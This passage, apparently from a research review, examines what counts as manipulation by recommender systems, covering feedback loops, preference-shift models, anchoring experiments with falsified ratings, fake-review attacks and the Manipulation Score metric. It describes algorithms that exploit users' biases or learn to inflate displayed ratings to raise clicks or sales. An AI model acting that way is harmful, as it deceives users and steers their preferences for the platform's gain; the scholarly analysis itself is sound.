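# What counts as manipulation by a recommender system: altered ratings, preference shifts and ordinary influence

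## Recommender systems and the disagreement over the word "manipulation"

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as videos, songs, news stories, social media posts or products in a shop. It differs from a search engine mainly in that the user doesn't have to ask for anything. Researchers have asked for more than a decade whether these systems manipulate their users, and the question is hard to answer partly because they use "manipulation" to mean different things. Some mean that a false score appears beside an item. Others mean that a user's tastes have changed, that the system exploits a weakness in the user's judgement, or that it influences people without their noticing.

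### How a video service chooses what to show

Ana, a hypothetical viewer, opens a video service most evenings and has so far watched mainly cooking videos. The service has to choose which videos to show her from an enormous catalogue. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey written partly by engineers at several large platforms, describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share.

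Before any personalization, staff and automated filters remove videos that break the service's rules. A fast, rough algorithm then cuts the remaining catalogue, possibly billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit Ana. A more precise model scores each candidate, usually by combining predictions of what Ana would do with the video (start it, finish it, share it) with other signals, such as the credibility of the source.

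Suppose the service scores each video by adding the probability that Ana starts it to four times the probability that she finishes it. A cooking video with a 50% chance of a start and a 10% chance of a finish scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A woodworking video with a 30% chance of a start and a 20% chance of a finish scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the service ranks it higher. Someone at the company chose to multiply the chance of a finish by four, but nobody there decided that Ana should see woodworking.

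A last step, re-ranking, compares the top candidates with one another, for instance to break up a run of near-identical videos. The list that Ana sees is called the slate. Work on re-ranking such as *From Generation to Consumption* (2025) still treats these stages as typical. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that "the algorithm" is several algorithms working together. A claim that "the recommender" did something to Ana is therefore a claim about their combined effect.

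The behaviour that the scoring model predicts is called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as a set of behaviours that arise in normal use of the platform and that people *think* correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement doesn't always reflect value, since Ana may finish a video because it was good or because she was too tired to look for the remote.

Ana starts the woodworking video, watches eleven of its twelve minutes and ignores the rest of the slate. The service logs all of this and uses the log as training data, so its predictions the next evening are slightly different.

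### Learning a taste or changing it

Three months later, Ana watches woodworking videos most evenings, and the service predicts this with high accuracy. The log could look the same whether she was always disposed to like woodworking and the service detected this, or she had no such taste and ninety evenings of well-chosen videos gave her one.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes how the loop works. The first recommendations make the user more likely to rate the recommended items. The system estimates the user's preferences from both the recommendations and the ratings, then uses the estimate to choose the next recommendations. The user's true preferences affect every rating, but the system never observes them, only the user's reactions to items it has already chosen to show.

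That is a problem even if Ana's tastes never change, because a service that rarely shows her woodworking will have little evidence of whether she likes it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes this bias in the data from a loop in which the recommendations alter the preferences themselves. Statistically correcting for what Ana was shown can help with the biased data, but it isn't enough on its own to determine whether her tastes have changed.

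A small mathematical model shows how thoroughly the two explanations can blur. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste as a vector $p$ of length one, whose components might stand for genres or themes, and each item as a vector $q$ of the same kind. The user's liking for the item is the inner product $p \cdot q$, which runs from −1 to 1. Each time the user consumes an item, the taste vector shifts in proportion to that liking,

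$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q)\,q,$$

where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the user is and the result is rescaled to length one. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. If the service recommends the same item every time, the liking after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$(p_t \cdot q)^{-2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left[(p_0 \cdot q)^{-2} - 1\right].$$

If Ana's initial liking for woodworking is a lukewarm 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, her liking rises to about 0.47 after ten videos, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. A service that announced on the first evening that Ana loved woodworking would be wrong then but right a month later. Dean and Morgenstern prove that in this model a recommender can do nearly as well as possible by picking any item the user mildly likes and repeating it. They also note that the system observes a user by recommending items, which changes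 the preferences it observes.

The update rule is an assumption, and real viewers get bored, which pushes the other way. But evidence from a real platform leaves a similar ambiguity. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a large short-video service. Between one and five in the morning, the service boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use among the treated users rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement outlasted the campaign by several weeks. The researchers attribute the increase to discovery: the service had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, the campaign revealed this, and the recommender adjusted. They support this explanation with changes in the later feeds and with differences between users who had previously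 seen more or less of such content.

Randomisation makes it credible that the campaign caused the rise. It is harder to establish whether the demand existed beforehand. If users began to like celebrity clips only after seeing the first few, they would also click on more of them, and the recommender would learn from those clicks too. The campaign may well have uncovered existing demand, but the size of the effect alone doesn't establish this.

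*Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) gives a method for judging, from a single snapshot of all users' ratings, whether a given rating reflects a recommendation or an intrinsic preference. The method needs assumptions about how recommendations affect ratings. Its two categories also don't quite match the question about Ana, who may have found a video through a recommendation and been disposed to like it all along.

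### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

So far, "taste" has stood for several different ideas. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Researchers can't observe these processes directly, so they use substitutes.

A stated preference is what Ana reports when asked, such as "I'd like to see more documentaries." People do not always answer honestly, and the wording of the question affects the answer. An inferred preference (economists say "revealed") is what an observer works out from her choices. Most commercial recommenders infer preferences from behaviour. According to Franklin and colleagues, the industry has largely dropped stated ratings because they predict behaviour less well.

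Even without noise, inferring Ana's preferences from her choices requires an assumption about how well she chooses. If she watches videos until two in the morning, a model that treats her as fully rational implies that she values them above sleep, while a model that allows for weak self-control may imply the opposite given the same log. Franklin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that observation cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality without normative assumptions. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, meaning what people want to want.

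Beliefs concern how things are, whereas preferences concern how one would like them to be. Ana may believe that woodworking is a cheap hobby, or that a particular channel is reliable. She also has beliefs about her own tastes, and these can be mistaken. Her behaviour is what she does, such as clicking, watching or buying a chisel.

A recommender can affect all of these in different ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Behaviour is the easiest to affect, since Ana picks mostly from what is on the screen. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which users followed recommendations closely even when these were random. The inferred preference is an estimate inside the system, so it can change without any change in Ana. Her stated preferences will shift if her real ones do, but they may also shift when her real ones stay the same,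 for example when a number on the screen influences the rating she gives.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a survey of what "manipulation" could mean when applied to AI, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) write that changes to recommender algorithms can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences. For beliefs and preferences, they cite a study of the welfare effects of social media and a study of search-engine rankings and elections. Both are relevant, but they are weaker evidence about a service like Ana's than the claim suggests, because a social network is more than its recommender and a search engine answers a query.

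Behaviour also shapes preferences. Franklin and colleagues stress that people often come to like what they have got used to doing. A service that tries only to get Ana to click may therefore change her tastes as a side effect.

### Two earlier uses of the word

Carroll and colleagues are mainly interested in manipulation by the AI system itself, including manipulation its designers never intended. In their section on recommender systems, they distinguish this from two earlier uses of the word.

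They attribute one meaning of "manipulation" to the 2013 paper "Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?" by Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang. They describe it as "the effect on users of showing artificially inflated ratings for specific content items". They add that a recommender algorithm usually cannot inflate ratings itself. The algorithm selects the items, and the rating shown beside each one normally comes from somewhere else.

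Carroll and colleagues attribute the other use to *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), which used simulated users to measure how far recommenders pull people from their original favourites. They object that this work conflates manipulation with influence and equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference". Because they put that phrase in quotation marks, a reader could easily take it for the 2022 paper's wording.

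Each use of the word covers cases that the other excludes. Suppose the service displays 4.8 stars beside a dull woodworking video that viewers actually rated 3.1. Ana, swayed by the number, gives it four stars and goes back to her cooking videos with her tastes unchanged. The service manipulated her on the ratings use but not on the preference-change use. Now suppose every displayed rating is accurate, and over three months her tastes drift from cooking to woodworking. This counts as manipulation only on the preference-change use.

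Both descriptions are second-hand, and the next two sections compare them with the original papers. The idea that changing preferences is already manipulation also appears outside this exchange. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, suggests that it "could plausibly count as manipulation". The word is also used for attacks on the recommender by outsiders, who submit fake reviews or ratings to push an item up or down, as in *Hijacking online reviews* (2026). Such attacks matter here only where the false ratings affect the people who see them.

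### What a definition is for, and how it can fail

Letting each research group define "manipulation" in its own way causes trouble, even if each states its definition, because other people act on the results. The word is an accusation, and a reader who learns that an algorithm scores high on manipulation will think that somebody has wronged the users. That conclusion doesn't follow if the score measured only a change in the users' tastes.

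Measurement also needs a definition, because a researcher has to decide what to count. That decision then affects products. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes how platforms choose an outcome as a concept, turn the concept into a metric, and use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers estimate the preference shifts a recommender would cause before they deploy it, and perhaps train it to avoid the problematic ones, which requires someone to decide which shifts are problematic.

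In law, a case can depend on a single element of the definition. Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States, while the United Kingdom does not require intent. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quote prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour, but only where physical or psychological harm results.

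A definition that counts every large change in taste as manipulation will include harmless cases. It would count Ana as manipulated, though she may be glad that the service led her to her new hobby. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that some users welcome the shift that a recommender causes.

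A test for changed preferences can also miss manipulative cases. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in, no longer out of interest. Ana could lose a month of evenings this way and still have the same tastes, so the test would find nothing. It would also find nothing if the service worked by keeping her tastes as they are. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a seller who bundles goods so that consuming them brings no surprises, and the buyer keeps buying without correcting her mistaken idea of her own tastes.

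Social scientists test their measures for both faults. The tests that Stray and colleagues list include content validity, which checks whether a measure captures all the relevant parts of a concept, and discriminant validity, which checks whether it captures something different from other measures. A manipulation score that only tracked how much people's tastes had changed would fail the second test, even if it tracked that change accurately.

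How much each fault matters depends on the use. A researcher screening thousands of accounts can tolerate false alarms if someone reviews the flagged cases, but a regulator issuing fines can't. A designer who penalises every change in taste gives the service an incentive to keep showing Ana cooking videos, whether or not she would have enjoyed anything else.

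## Manipulation as changing the ratings users see

False ratings are easy to study because a researcher can change the number a recommender would display and watch what users do. Two research groups did this in studies published between 2003 and 2018, first with films and later with television programmes, jokes and the prices people would pay for songs. Their results help explain why Ana might give four stars to a dull woodworking video with a false 4.8 beside it. They are less help in defining manipulation, because the researchers weren't trying to define it.

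### Films that people had already rated

MovieLens is a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Its users rate films they have seen, and the site predicts how they would rate others. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether seeing a prediction affects the rating a user gives. They had MovieLens users re-rate films they had already rated, sometimes with a supposed prediction on the screen. To make the altered predictions, they raised or lowered the user's earlier rating by one point.

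Users were fairly consistent when they re-rated films without seeing a prediction. The lecture slides *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009) put this consistency at 60% and note that it rose when users saw an accurate prediction. Users who saw a prediction one point too high tended to rate the film higher than before, and those who saw one a point too low tended to rate it lower.

These users were rating films from memory, and they may have seen some of them long before. Someone who can't remember whether a film deserved three stars or four may reasonably use the rating on the screen as a guide. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a displayed rating can sway people who have just watched a film and know what they thought of it.

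### Anchoring

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the way a previously seen number pulls a later judgement towards it. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, although the subjects could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question. The usual explanation is that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

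A displayed rating differs from the wheel in two ways. There is a correct number of African countries, so an experimenter can measure how far the wheel skewed people's estimates, but there is no such standard for how much Ana should like a video. The rating also looks like evidence, unlike the wheel's number. If the service claims to have worked out from her viewing history that she would give the video 4.5 stars, she has some reason to take that seriously. A displayed rating might therefore influence people simply because they saw a number, or because they trust its source.

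### Three laboratory studies

Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang tried to separate these explanations in the three experiments reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). An earlier version, the 2011 workshop paper *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the results in detail.

In the first study, 206 people watched an episode of a situation comedy they had never seen and rated it from one to five stars, in half-star steps. Before watching, some read that "our recommender system" predicted they would give it 4.5 stars and others read 1.5, but the researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 stars among viewers who saw 4.5, 2.78 among those who saw 1.5, and 3.22 in a control group that saw no number. The 0.70-star gap between the first two groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, conventionally a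 medium-to-large effect.

Two other groups saw the number only after the episode, just before rating it. The effect was similar, with average ratings of 3.43 and 2.88, and the researchers found no significant difference between showing the number before and after the episode.

The last two groups saw the number before the episode, but with a warning that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The gap shrank to 0.25 stars (3.08 against 2.83) and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the effect can't be purely numerical, because it depends on how reliable the system seems. This conclusion also appears in the abstract of the 2013 paper.

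The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. The workshop paper reports an effect of 0.16 standard deviations under the warning, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.27. It also tests the two gaps separately, although the claim is about the difference between them. The warning reduced the gap by 0.45 stars, with a standard error of about 0.35 by a rough calculation from the published figures, so the reduction could well be due to chance. It's plausible that people discount a system they distrust, but this experiment was too small to establish that firmly.

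The second study used a real recommender, which predicted a person's rating of an unseen programme from their ratings of programmes that other people tend to rate similarly. Each of the 197 participants watched a programme with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars, which left room to raise or lower the displayed prediction by 1.5. The participant's rating minus the true prediction averaged +0.40 for people who saw a raised prediction, −0.12 for those who saw a lowered one, +0.13 for those who saw the true one and +0.14 for those who saw none. The raised and lowered groups clearly differed from each other, but their differences from the true-prediction group were at most marginally significant.

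### How the effect grows with the alteration

The third study tested whether small alterations have small effects or whether people respond only to large alterations. Sixty-one people rated 50 jokes so the recommender could predict their taste, then rated 40 more with a predicted rating beside each. The researchers left ten of these predictions alone and raised or lowered the other thirty by between half a star and one and a half stars.

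| Change to the displayed prediction (stars) | Average rating minus true prediction (stars) |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| none | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

A straight line fits these averages well, rising by about 0.35 stars for every star of alteration. Compared with the unaltered jokes, raising the prediction by 1.5 stars raised ratings by 0.73, while lowering it by the same amount lowered them by only 0.33, though the researchers found no significant difference between the upward and downward slopes. The correlation between alteration and response averaged 0.37 across individuals but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few participants tended to move away from the displayed prediction.

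The figure of 0.35 comes from ratings of jokes and may not apply to other items. In both television studies, the high and low ratings shown to users were three stars apart, and the ratings users gave differed by 0.70 and 0.52 stars, or roughly 0.2 stars for each star of difference in the rating shown.

The service has inflated the woodworking video's rating by 1.7 stars, slightly more than the largest alteration in the joke study. At the rates from the three studies, this would raise the average viewer's own rating by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 stars. If Ana would otherwise have given the video three stars, the inflated rating could have raised hers to four, but that would be a larger effect than average. The estimate also depends on people responding to an average of other viewers' ratings as they do to a personal prediction, which is what the study participants thought they were seeing.

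### What people will pay for a song

In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same four researchers next asked participants how much they would pay for digital songs they didn't own. Each song had a star rating, which participants took to be a prediction of how much they would like it. In the first experiment the ratings were random. In the second, the researchers added errors to a real recommender's predictions.

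Randomly assigned star ratings raised the prices participants were willing to pay. The researchers' summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2018), puts the increase in the first experiment at 12% to 17% for each extra star. The Carlson School of Management, where two of the four researchers worked, gives 10% to 15%. The difference probably reflects which experiments and statistical models each figure covers. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates in the paper's online appendix correspond to increases of very roughly 18%, 13% and 10% per star in the three experiments.

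The regressions in the appendix also include the recommender's unaltered estimate of how much each participant would like each song, which allows a comparison between the effects of the displayed rating and real taste. In the first experiment, an extra displayed star raised the price a little more than half as much as an extra star of estimated liking. In the other two, it raised the price about a quarter as much. These are substantial effects, given that the displayed ratings contained no information.

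Paying more for a highly rated song can be rational. In the first experiment, listening to a sample was optional, and someone who skipped it and believed that five stars reflected their own past ratings had a reason to expect a good song. Their response was sensible given the evidence they had, although the researchers had deceived them about that evidence. The third experiment tested this explanation by making everyone listen to a sample of each song before naming a price. The displayed rating still raised the price, and there was no sign that its effect faded as participants worked through the list.

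### A changed preference or a changed answer

Ana's four stars could mean that the false rating made her like the video more, or that she liked it no more than she would have anyway but gave a higher number when asked. Only the first would be a changed preference under Franklin and colleagues' definition of a preference as a process that produces liking or disliking.

The timing result from the first television study favours the second reading. A rating shown after the episode can't have changed how funny viewers found it while watching, yet it moved their own ratings about as much as one shown beforehand. The workshop paper concludes that anchoring probably operates while the viewer is forming a response. Later work by the group supports part of this. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that showing a rating on the same scale people use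 to answer contributes to the bias. People who have just seen a rating in stars and must answer in stars can reuse the number directly.

They also found that this match isn't the whole explanation. The song experiments support that finding, because a participant can't simply copy a four-star rating into a price. How much the song seemed to be worth must have changed, even among people who had just heard it, though that change in judgement might last only a minute.

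The difficulty arises partly because people may not have a fixed preference before they are asked. The 2013 abstract describes the displayed rating as an anchor for the consumer's "constructed preference", a term from decision research which suggests that people work out what they prefer partly while answering. If Ana had no settled view of the video until the service asked for one, her answer could not have misreported an earlier preference.

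The group describes the effect inconsistently. The MIT Sloan Management Review article claims that recommendations "actually shape" preferences, while *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) treats anchored ratings as a distorted view of what users prefer, which implies that the preference did not change. The second interpretation is safer for the television and joke studies, because they measured only people's answers shortly after seeing the number. A better test of whether preferences changed would be to remove all ratings from the screen some weeks later and see whether people who had seen inflated ones chose similar programmes more often.

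### A method rather than a definition

Carroll and colleagues describe the 2013 paper as a study of artificially inflated ratings. This fits part of the experiments, but the researchers also lowered ratings. They don't define manipulation as showing inflated ratings, and neither the 2011 workshop version nor the abstract of the 2013 paper contains a definition.

The experimenters showed people false ratings to test whether a displayed rating affects their preferences, which required varying the rating while keeping everything else the same. The manipulation in the paper's title, if there was any, would be the resulting change in consumers' preferences rather than the false ratings themselves.

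This is easy to miss because the workshop paper uses "manipulate" in three senses. The researchers "manipulated" the timing and size of the predictions, which is the ordinary scientific word for varying a factor. They also mention agents who might manipulate the system in their own favour. The third sense, the only one that matches the title, appears where they ask whether anchoring is "strong enough to manipulate a consumer's perceptions" of an experience as it happens.

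Read this way, the title's question is closer to the second of the two uses of "manipulation" that Carroll and colleagues identify, which is moving people's preferences. The two uses have more in common than the survey suggests, because both concern a recommender's effect on what people like. They differ in whether that effect comes from false ratings, as in the first use, or from the choice of items.

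Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later adopted a less accusatory term, "preference pollution." *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) defines it as an effect of recommendations on the preferences users state after consuming an item, when retailers, designers and users all expect no such effect. They write that recommenders are meant to influence what people choose before consumption. They object that the influence carries over into the rating, which the system then treats as an independent report of what the user thought.

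### Fake reviews and attacks on the system

Computer scientists also use "manipulation" to describe attacks on a recommender from outside. A seller might create many false accounts and use them to rate its own product highly and its competitors' products poorly, so that the recommender gives customers distorted results. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) study how much damage such attacks can do to systems that predict one user's taste from other users' ratings.

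For a class of algorithms that they call linear, they prove that

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the share of the data that comes from fraudsters and $n$ is the number of products that the customer has already rated. Distortion here measures how far the system's predicted probabilities differ from those it would have produced without the false data, averaged over those $n$ products. When the system only has to predict whether someone will like a product or not, the loss in accuracy is at most the square root of half this quantity. If fraudsters supply 10% of the ratings and the customer has rated 21 products, the bound on distortion is 0.105/21, or 0.005, and the loss in accuracy is at most about 5 percentage points. A system that would have been right 80% of the time is still right about 75% of the time.

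As the customer rates more products, it becomes clearer that honest users resemble her more than the false accounts do, so the algorithm gives the false data less weight. This protection isn't generally guaranteed with nearest-neighbour methods, which look for the accounts most similar to hers and can keep selecting false ones.

Yan and Van Roy measure the harm from manipulation as a loss of accuracy in the system. They assume that a customer who inspects a product then rates it according to her own taste, so their model has no term for a false rating that changes her opinion. Anchoring makes that assumption doubtful. If a fake 4.8 leads honest viewers to rate a video half a star higher than they otherwise would, their ratings will help keep the score up after the fraudster has gone. Sami similarly concludes from the MovieLens experiment that manipulation can be "(somewhat) self-sustaining".

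Ana may see the same 4.8 stars whether the cause is fraud or an altered display. If a seller bought fake reviews and the service correctly averaged all the reviews it received, the seller deceived her and the service was partly a victim. If an employee of the service typed in 4.8, the service deceived her.

### Testing the narrow definition

Under the narrow definition, a service manipulates a user when it displays a rating that it has falsified. The 2013 researchers don't propose this definition, but someone could adopt it because it identifies a specific act that most people would call deceptive. An auditor with access to the records could check for that act without working out what Ana's tastes were before or what they would have become.

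Whether a displayed rating is falsified depends on what it is supposed to show. If it is an average of other people's ratings, the true value can be calculated from those ratings. If it is a personal prediction, there isn't yet any fact about how Ana will rate the video, so the display can only be false about what the system predicted. Suppose the system predicts 3 stars, the service shows 4.5 to increase viewing, and Ana would have given the video 4.5 without any prompting. The displayed number was more accurate than the system's prediction, but the service still misled her about where it came from.

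The definition's main weakness is that it leaves out the choice of which items to show and in what order, which can steer people even when every displayed rating is accurate. Netflix, for example, filtered its recommendations by which films were in stock, according to the workshop paper. A shop could go further and leave the best-rated cheap drill off Ana's slate so that she buys a more expensive one, while showing her only accurate ratings.

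Adding an item that few people want can change which of the other items they choose. In *Decoy Effects in Financial Service E-Sales Systems*, Teppan and Felfernig (2011) asked people, mostly students, to imagine investing 5,000 euros. One group chose between public bonds, gold and mixed funds. Another group could also choose shares, which offered a higher return at much greater risk. Although the mixed funds were described the same way to both groups, significantly more people chose them when shares were on the list, apparently because the funds now looked like a compromise between extremes.

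On a real service it is harder to tell how much of a recommendation's effect comes from which items users are shown and how much from the information the recommendation carries. *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a field experiment on MovieLens, separates the two by randomising which films each user saw recommended and asking users what they expected of films they hadn't watched. Under the narrow definition, only the effect of false information counts as manipulation.

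### Whether an algorithm can inflate a rating

Carroll and colleagues, who are interested in manipulation by the AI system itself, object that the algorithm usually doesn't set the displayed rating. If the algorithm doesn't control the rating, training can't teach it to display a false 4.8, no matter how much that would increase viewing.

The people who run the service can change the number, however, and the experiments give them a motive. *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020), an article from Emory University's business school about Bockstedt's work with the group, asks what would stop companies from using anchoring to promote more expensive products. One practical limit is that users can detect systems that manipulate their predictions, as Cosley and colleagues found, and a service that inflated everything might lose its customers' trust. But the risk is still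 real enough to concern a regulator or a consumer group, whether a person or an algorithm inflates the ratings. This example doesn't answer Carroll and colleagues, though, because a person decided to deceive and the algorithm played no part in that decision.

Honest mistakes are a harder case for the objection. When a service displays personal predictions, the algorithm does produce the number, and it is often wrong. The recommender in the song experiments had a typical error of about 0.78 stars, which is within the range of the deliberate alterations in the joke study. A user can't tell an honest error from a deliberate one of the same size, so both should pull her rating equally. In the second television study, people who saw true predictions gave the same average rating as people who saw none. This is consistent with the predictions having pulled individual ratings up or down, because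 errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

A simple model shows what such errors do to the system. Let $u$ be the rating a user would give with no number on the screen, $d$ the displayed prediction and $k$ the strength of the pull. Her reported rating is then $u + k(d-u)$, and the error that the system can measure is

$$d - [u + k(d-u)] = (1-k)(d-u).$$

With the joke study's $k$ of 0.35, a prediction that is one star too high raises the user's rating by 0.35 stars, so the prediction looks only 0.65 stars too high. The recommender therefore appears more accurate than it is, and it learns from a rating that it influenced.

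This is hard to call manipulation, because nobody falsified anything. A definition broad enough to include honest errors would no longer require the clear deceptive act that made the narrow definition attractive. Training an algorithm only for accuracy also appears not to encourage inflated ratings. Under the model, anchoring reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the measured error is still smallest when $d$ equals $u$.

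That would change if a company let the algorithm set the displayed number and trained it to increase sales. The song experiments suggest that higher numbers would bring in more money, at least until customers noticed. The algorithm could learn to show higher numbers even if nobody at the company had decided to deceive customers.

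## Manipulation as a move away from initial preferences

Zhu and colleagues set out to measure how recommenders steer users by choosing and ordering items, without any false ratings. New recommender algorithms keep getting more clicks than old ones, which may be because they predict people's tastes better or because they are better at exploiting people's bounded rationality.

Bounded rationality is the idea that people try to make good decisions but have limited memory, time and attention. These limits lead to predictable mistakes, such as the anchoring described in the previous section. An algorithm trained to get clicks may learn to exploit any mistake that produces them, and no one can tell from the number of clicks whether it has.

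The October 2022 preprint uses "manipulation" to mean that a recommender exploits such "psychological weaknesses and biases" to improve its measured performance, whether or not anybody intended it. The revised version, which Zhu and colleagues released in December 2023 for the journal *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, keeps that description and adds a formal condition. Under this condition, a recommender manipulates a user's preferences if they change during the interaction and the change increases the platform's revenue, for example through more clicks or purchases. Ana's new taste for woodworking would therefore count as manipulation if it made her watch more, even if the service exploited no weakness.

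### Scoring every item in advance

The researchers tested algorithms on simulated users because experiments on a live platform are costly and could reduce its revenue. The core of their framework, Mirror, is a program that predicts clicks. It returns $M(u,q,d,D)$, the probability that a user in state $u$, who may have typed a search query $q$, clicks on item $d$ when it appears in the list $D$.

Before any recommendation, each simulated user sees every item in a list by itself. The probability that the user clicks on the item, $M(u^0,q,d,\{d\})$, is the user's initial preference score for it. There are no neighbouring items or earlier recommendations to affect this score. The $K$ items with the highest scores count as the user's favourites for the rest of the test. This couldn't be done with Ana, because she would have to judge every video in the catalogue one at a time.

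The researchers then collect training data using two extreme strategies, one that ranks items by the initial scores and one that aims only for clicks. This step is needed because a real recommender learns from the previous system's logs. They mix the two sets of logs in different proportions to test whether an algorithm picks up manipulation from its training data. Each algorithm trains on a mixture and then recommends items to the same simulated users, and the researchers compute the metrics from the resulting clicks.

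### The Manipulation Score

Two simpler quantities go into the score. The click-through rate (CTR) is the average probability of a click over the $N$ items in a list, and the favourite click-through ratio (FCTR) is the share of clicks that go to favourites:

$$\mathrm{CTR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}M(u,q,d_i,D),\qquad \mathrm{FCTR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(d_i\in\mathcal F)\,M(u,q,d_i,D)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}M(u,q,d_i,D)}.$$

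Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of favourites, and $\mathbb{1}(d_i\in\mathcal F)$ equals 1 for a favourite and 0 for any other item.

Suppose system A shows Ana 100 videos and she clicks on 10, of which 8 are favourites. System B also shows her 100 videos, and she clicks on 20, of which 9 are favourites. System B has a higher CTR than system A (0.20 compared with 0.10) but a lower FCTR (0.45 compared with 0.80), even though Ana clicked on one more favourite with system B.

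The Manipulation Score compares a list $D$ with an "unbiased" ranking $U$ of the same items, which is meant to follow the user's initial preferences:

$$\mathrm{ManiScore}=\exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{\mathrm{FCTR}_U-\mathrm{FCTR}_D}{\mathrm{FCTR}_U+\mathrm{FCTR}_D},0\right\}+\max\left\{\frac{\mathrm{CTR}_D-\mathrm{CTR}_U}{\mathrm{CTR}_U+\mathrm{CTR}_D},0\right\}\right).$$

The first term measures how far the share of clicks on favourites has fallen, and the second how far the click rate has risen. If several rankings qualify as unbiased, $\mathrm{FCTR}_U$ is the lowest share among them and $\mathrm{CTR}_U$ the highest click rate, which gives the tested list the benefit of the doubt. A score of 1 means no manipulation, and the upper limit is $e^2$, about 7.4. (Both versions of the paper state that the score rises with FCTR and falls with CTR, but the formula does the opposite.)

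Ana's clicks alone don't determine a score, because the formula needs an unbiased ranking for comparison. If A's 100 videos are in unbiased order and B shows the same videos in a different order, B's score is

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.80-0.45}{0.80+0.45}+\frac{0.20-0.10}{0.20+0.10}\right)=\exp(0.28+0.33)\approx 1.85.$$

This is a high score, since a strategy that always picks the order with the most clicks averages only 1.38 in the paper's search experiment. Yet Ana clicked on more favourites under B. Whether her eleven other clicks did her any harm depends on what she thought of those videos, which the score doesn't measure.

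Zhu and colleagues provide a clearer case by simulating a traveller choosing transport. The traveller's favourite option is fast and expensive, with a travel time of 0.1 and a price of 0.8 in arbitrary units. A slow, cheap option (0.8 and 0.2) is slightly less attractive overall. A decoy (1.0 and 0.4) makes the cheap option more attractive. Unlike the decoy in the investment experiment described earlier, this one is simply a worse version of the option it promotes, both slower and more expensive.

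The favourite receives 49.9% of the clicks when it is at the top of the list. When the cheap option and its decoy take the top two places, the favourite's share falls to 24.2%, while the click rate rises from 25.6% to 26.4%. If the first order is the unbiased ranking, the second order scores about 1.44, and nearly all of that comes from the favourite's lost share.

The formal definition of an unbiased ranking doesn't quite support this calculation. It requires only that click probabilities never rise from the top of the list to the bottom. The decoy list has click probabilities of 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19, so it would count as unbiased and score 1. Elsewhere the researchers describe their unbiased strategy as ranking items by their initial scores, which avoids the problem and is presumably what they intended.

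### Preference Shift

The Manipulation Score applies to one list at a time. To measure change over a longer period, the researchers score every item alone again after $r$ rounds of recommendations and rank the user's current favourites. Preference Shift compares this ranking, $\mathcal L_r$, with the original one, $\mathcal L_0$:

$$PS_r=1-(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|\mathcal L_{0,:d}\cap\mathcal L_{r,:d}|}{d}.$$

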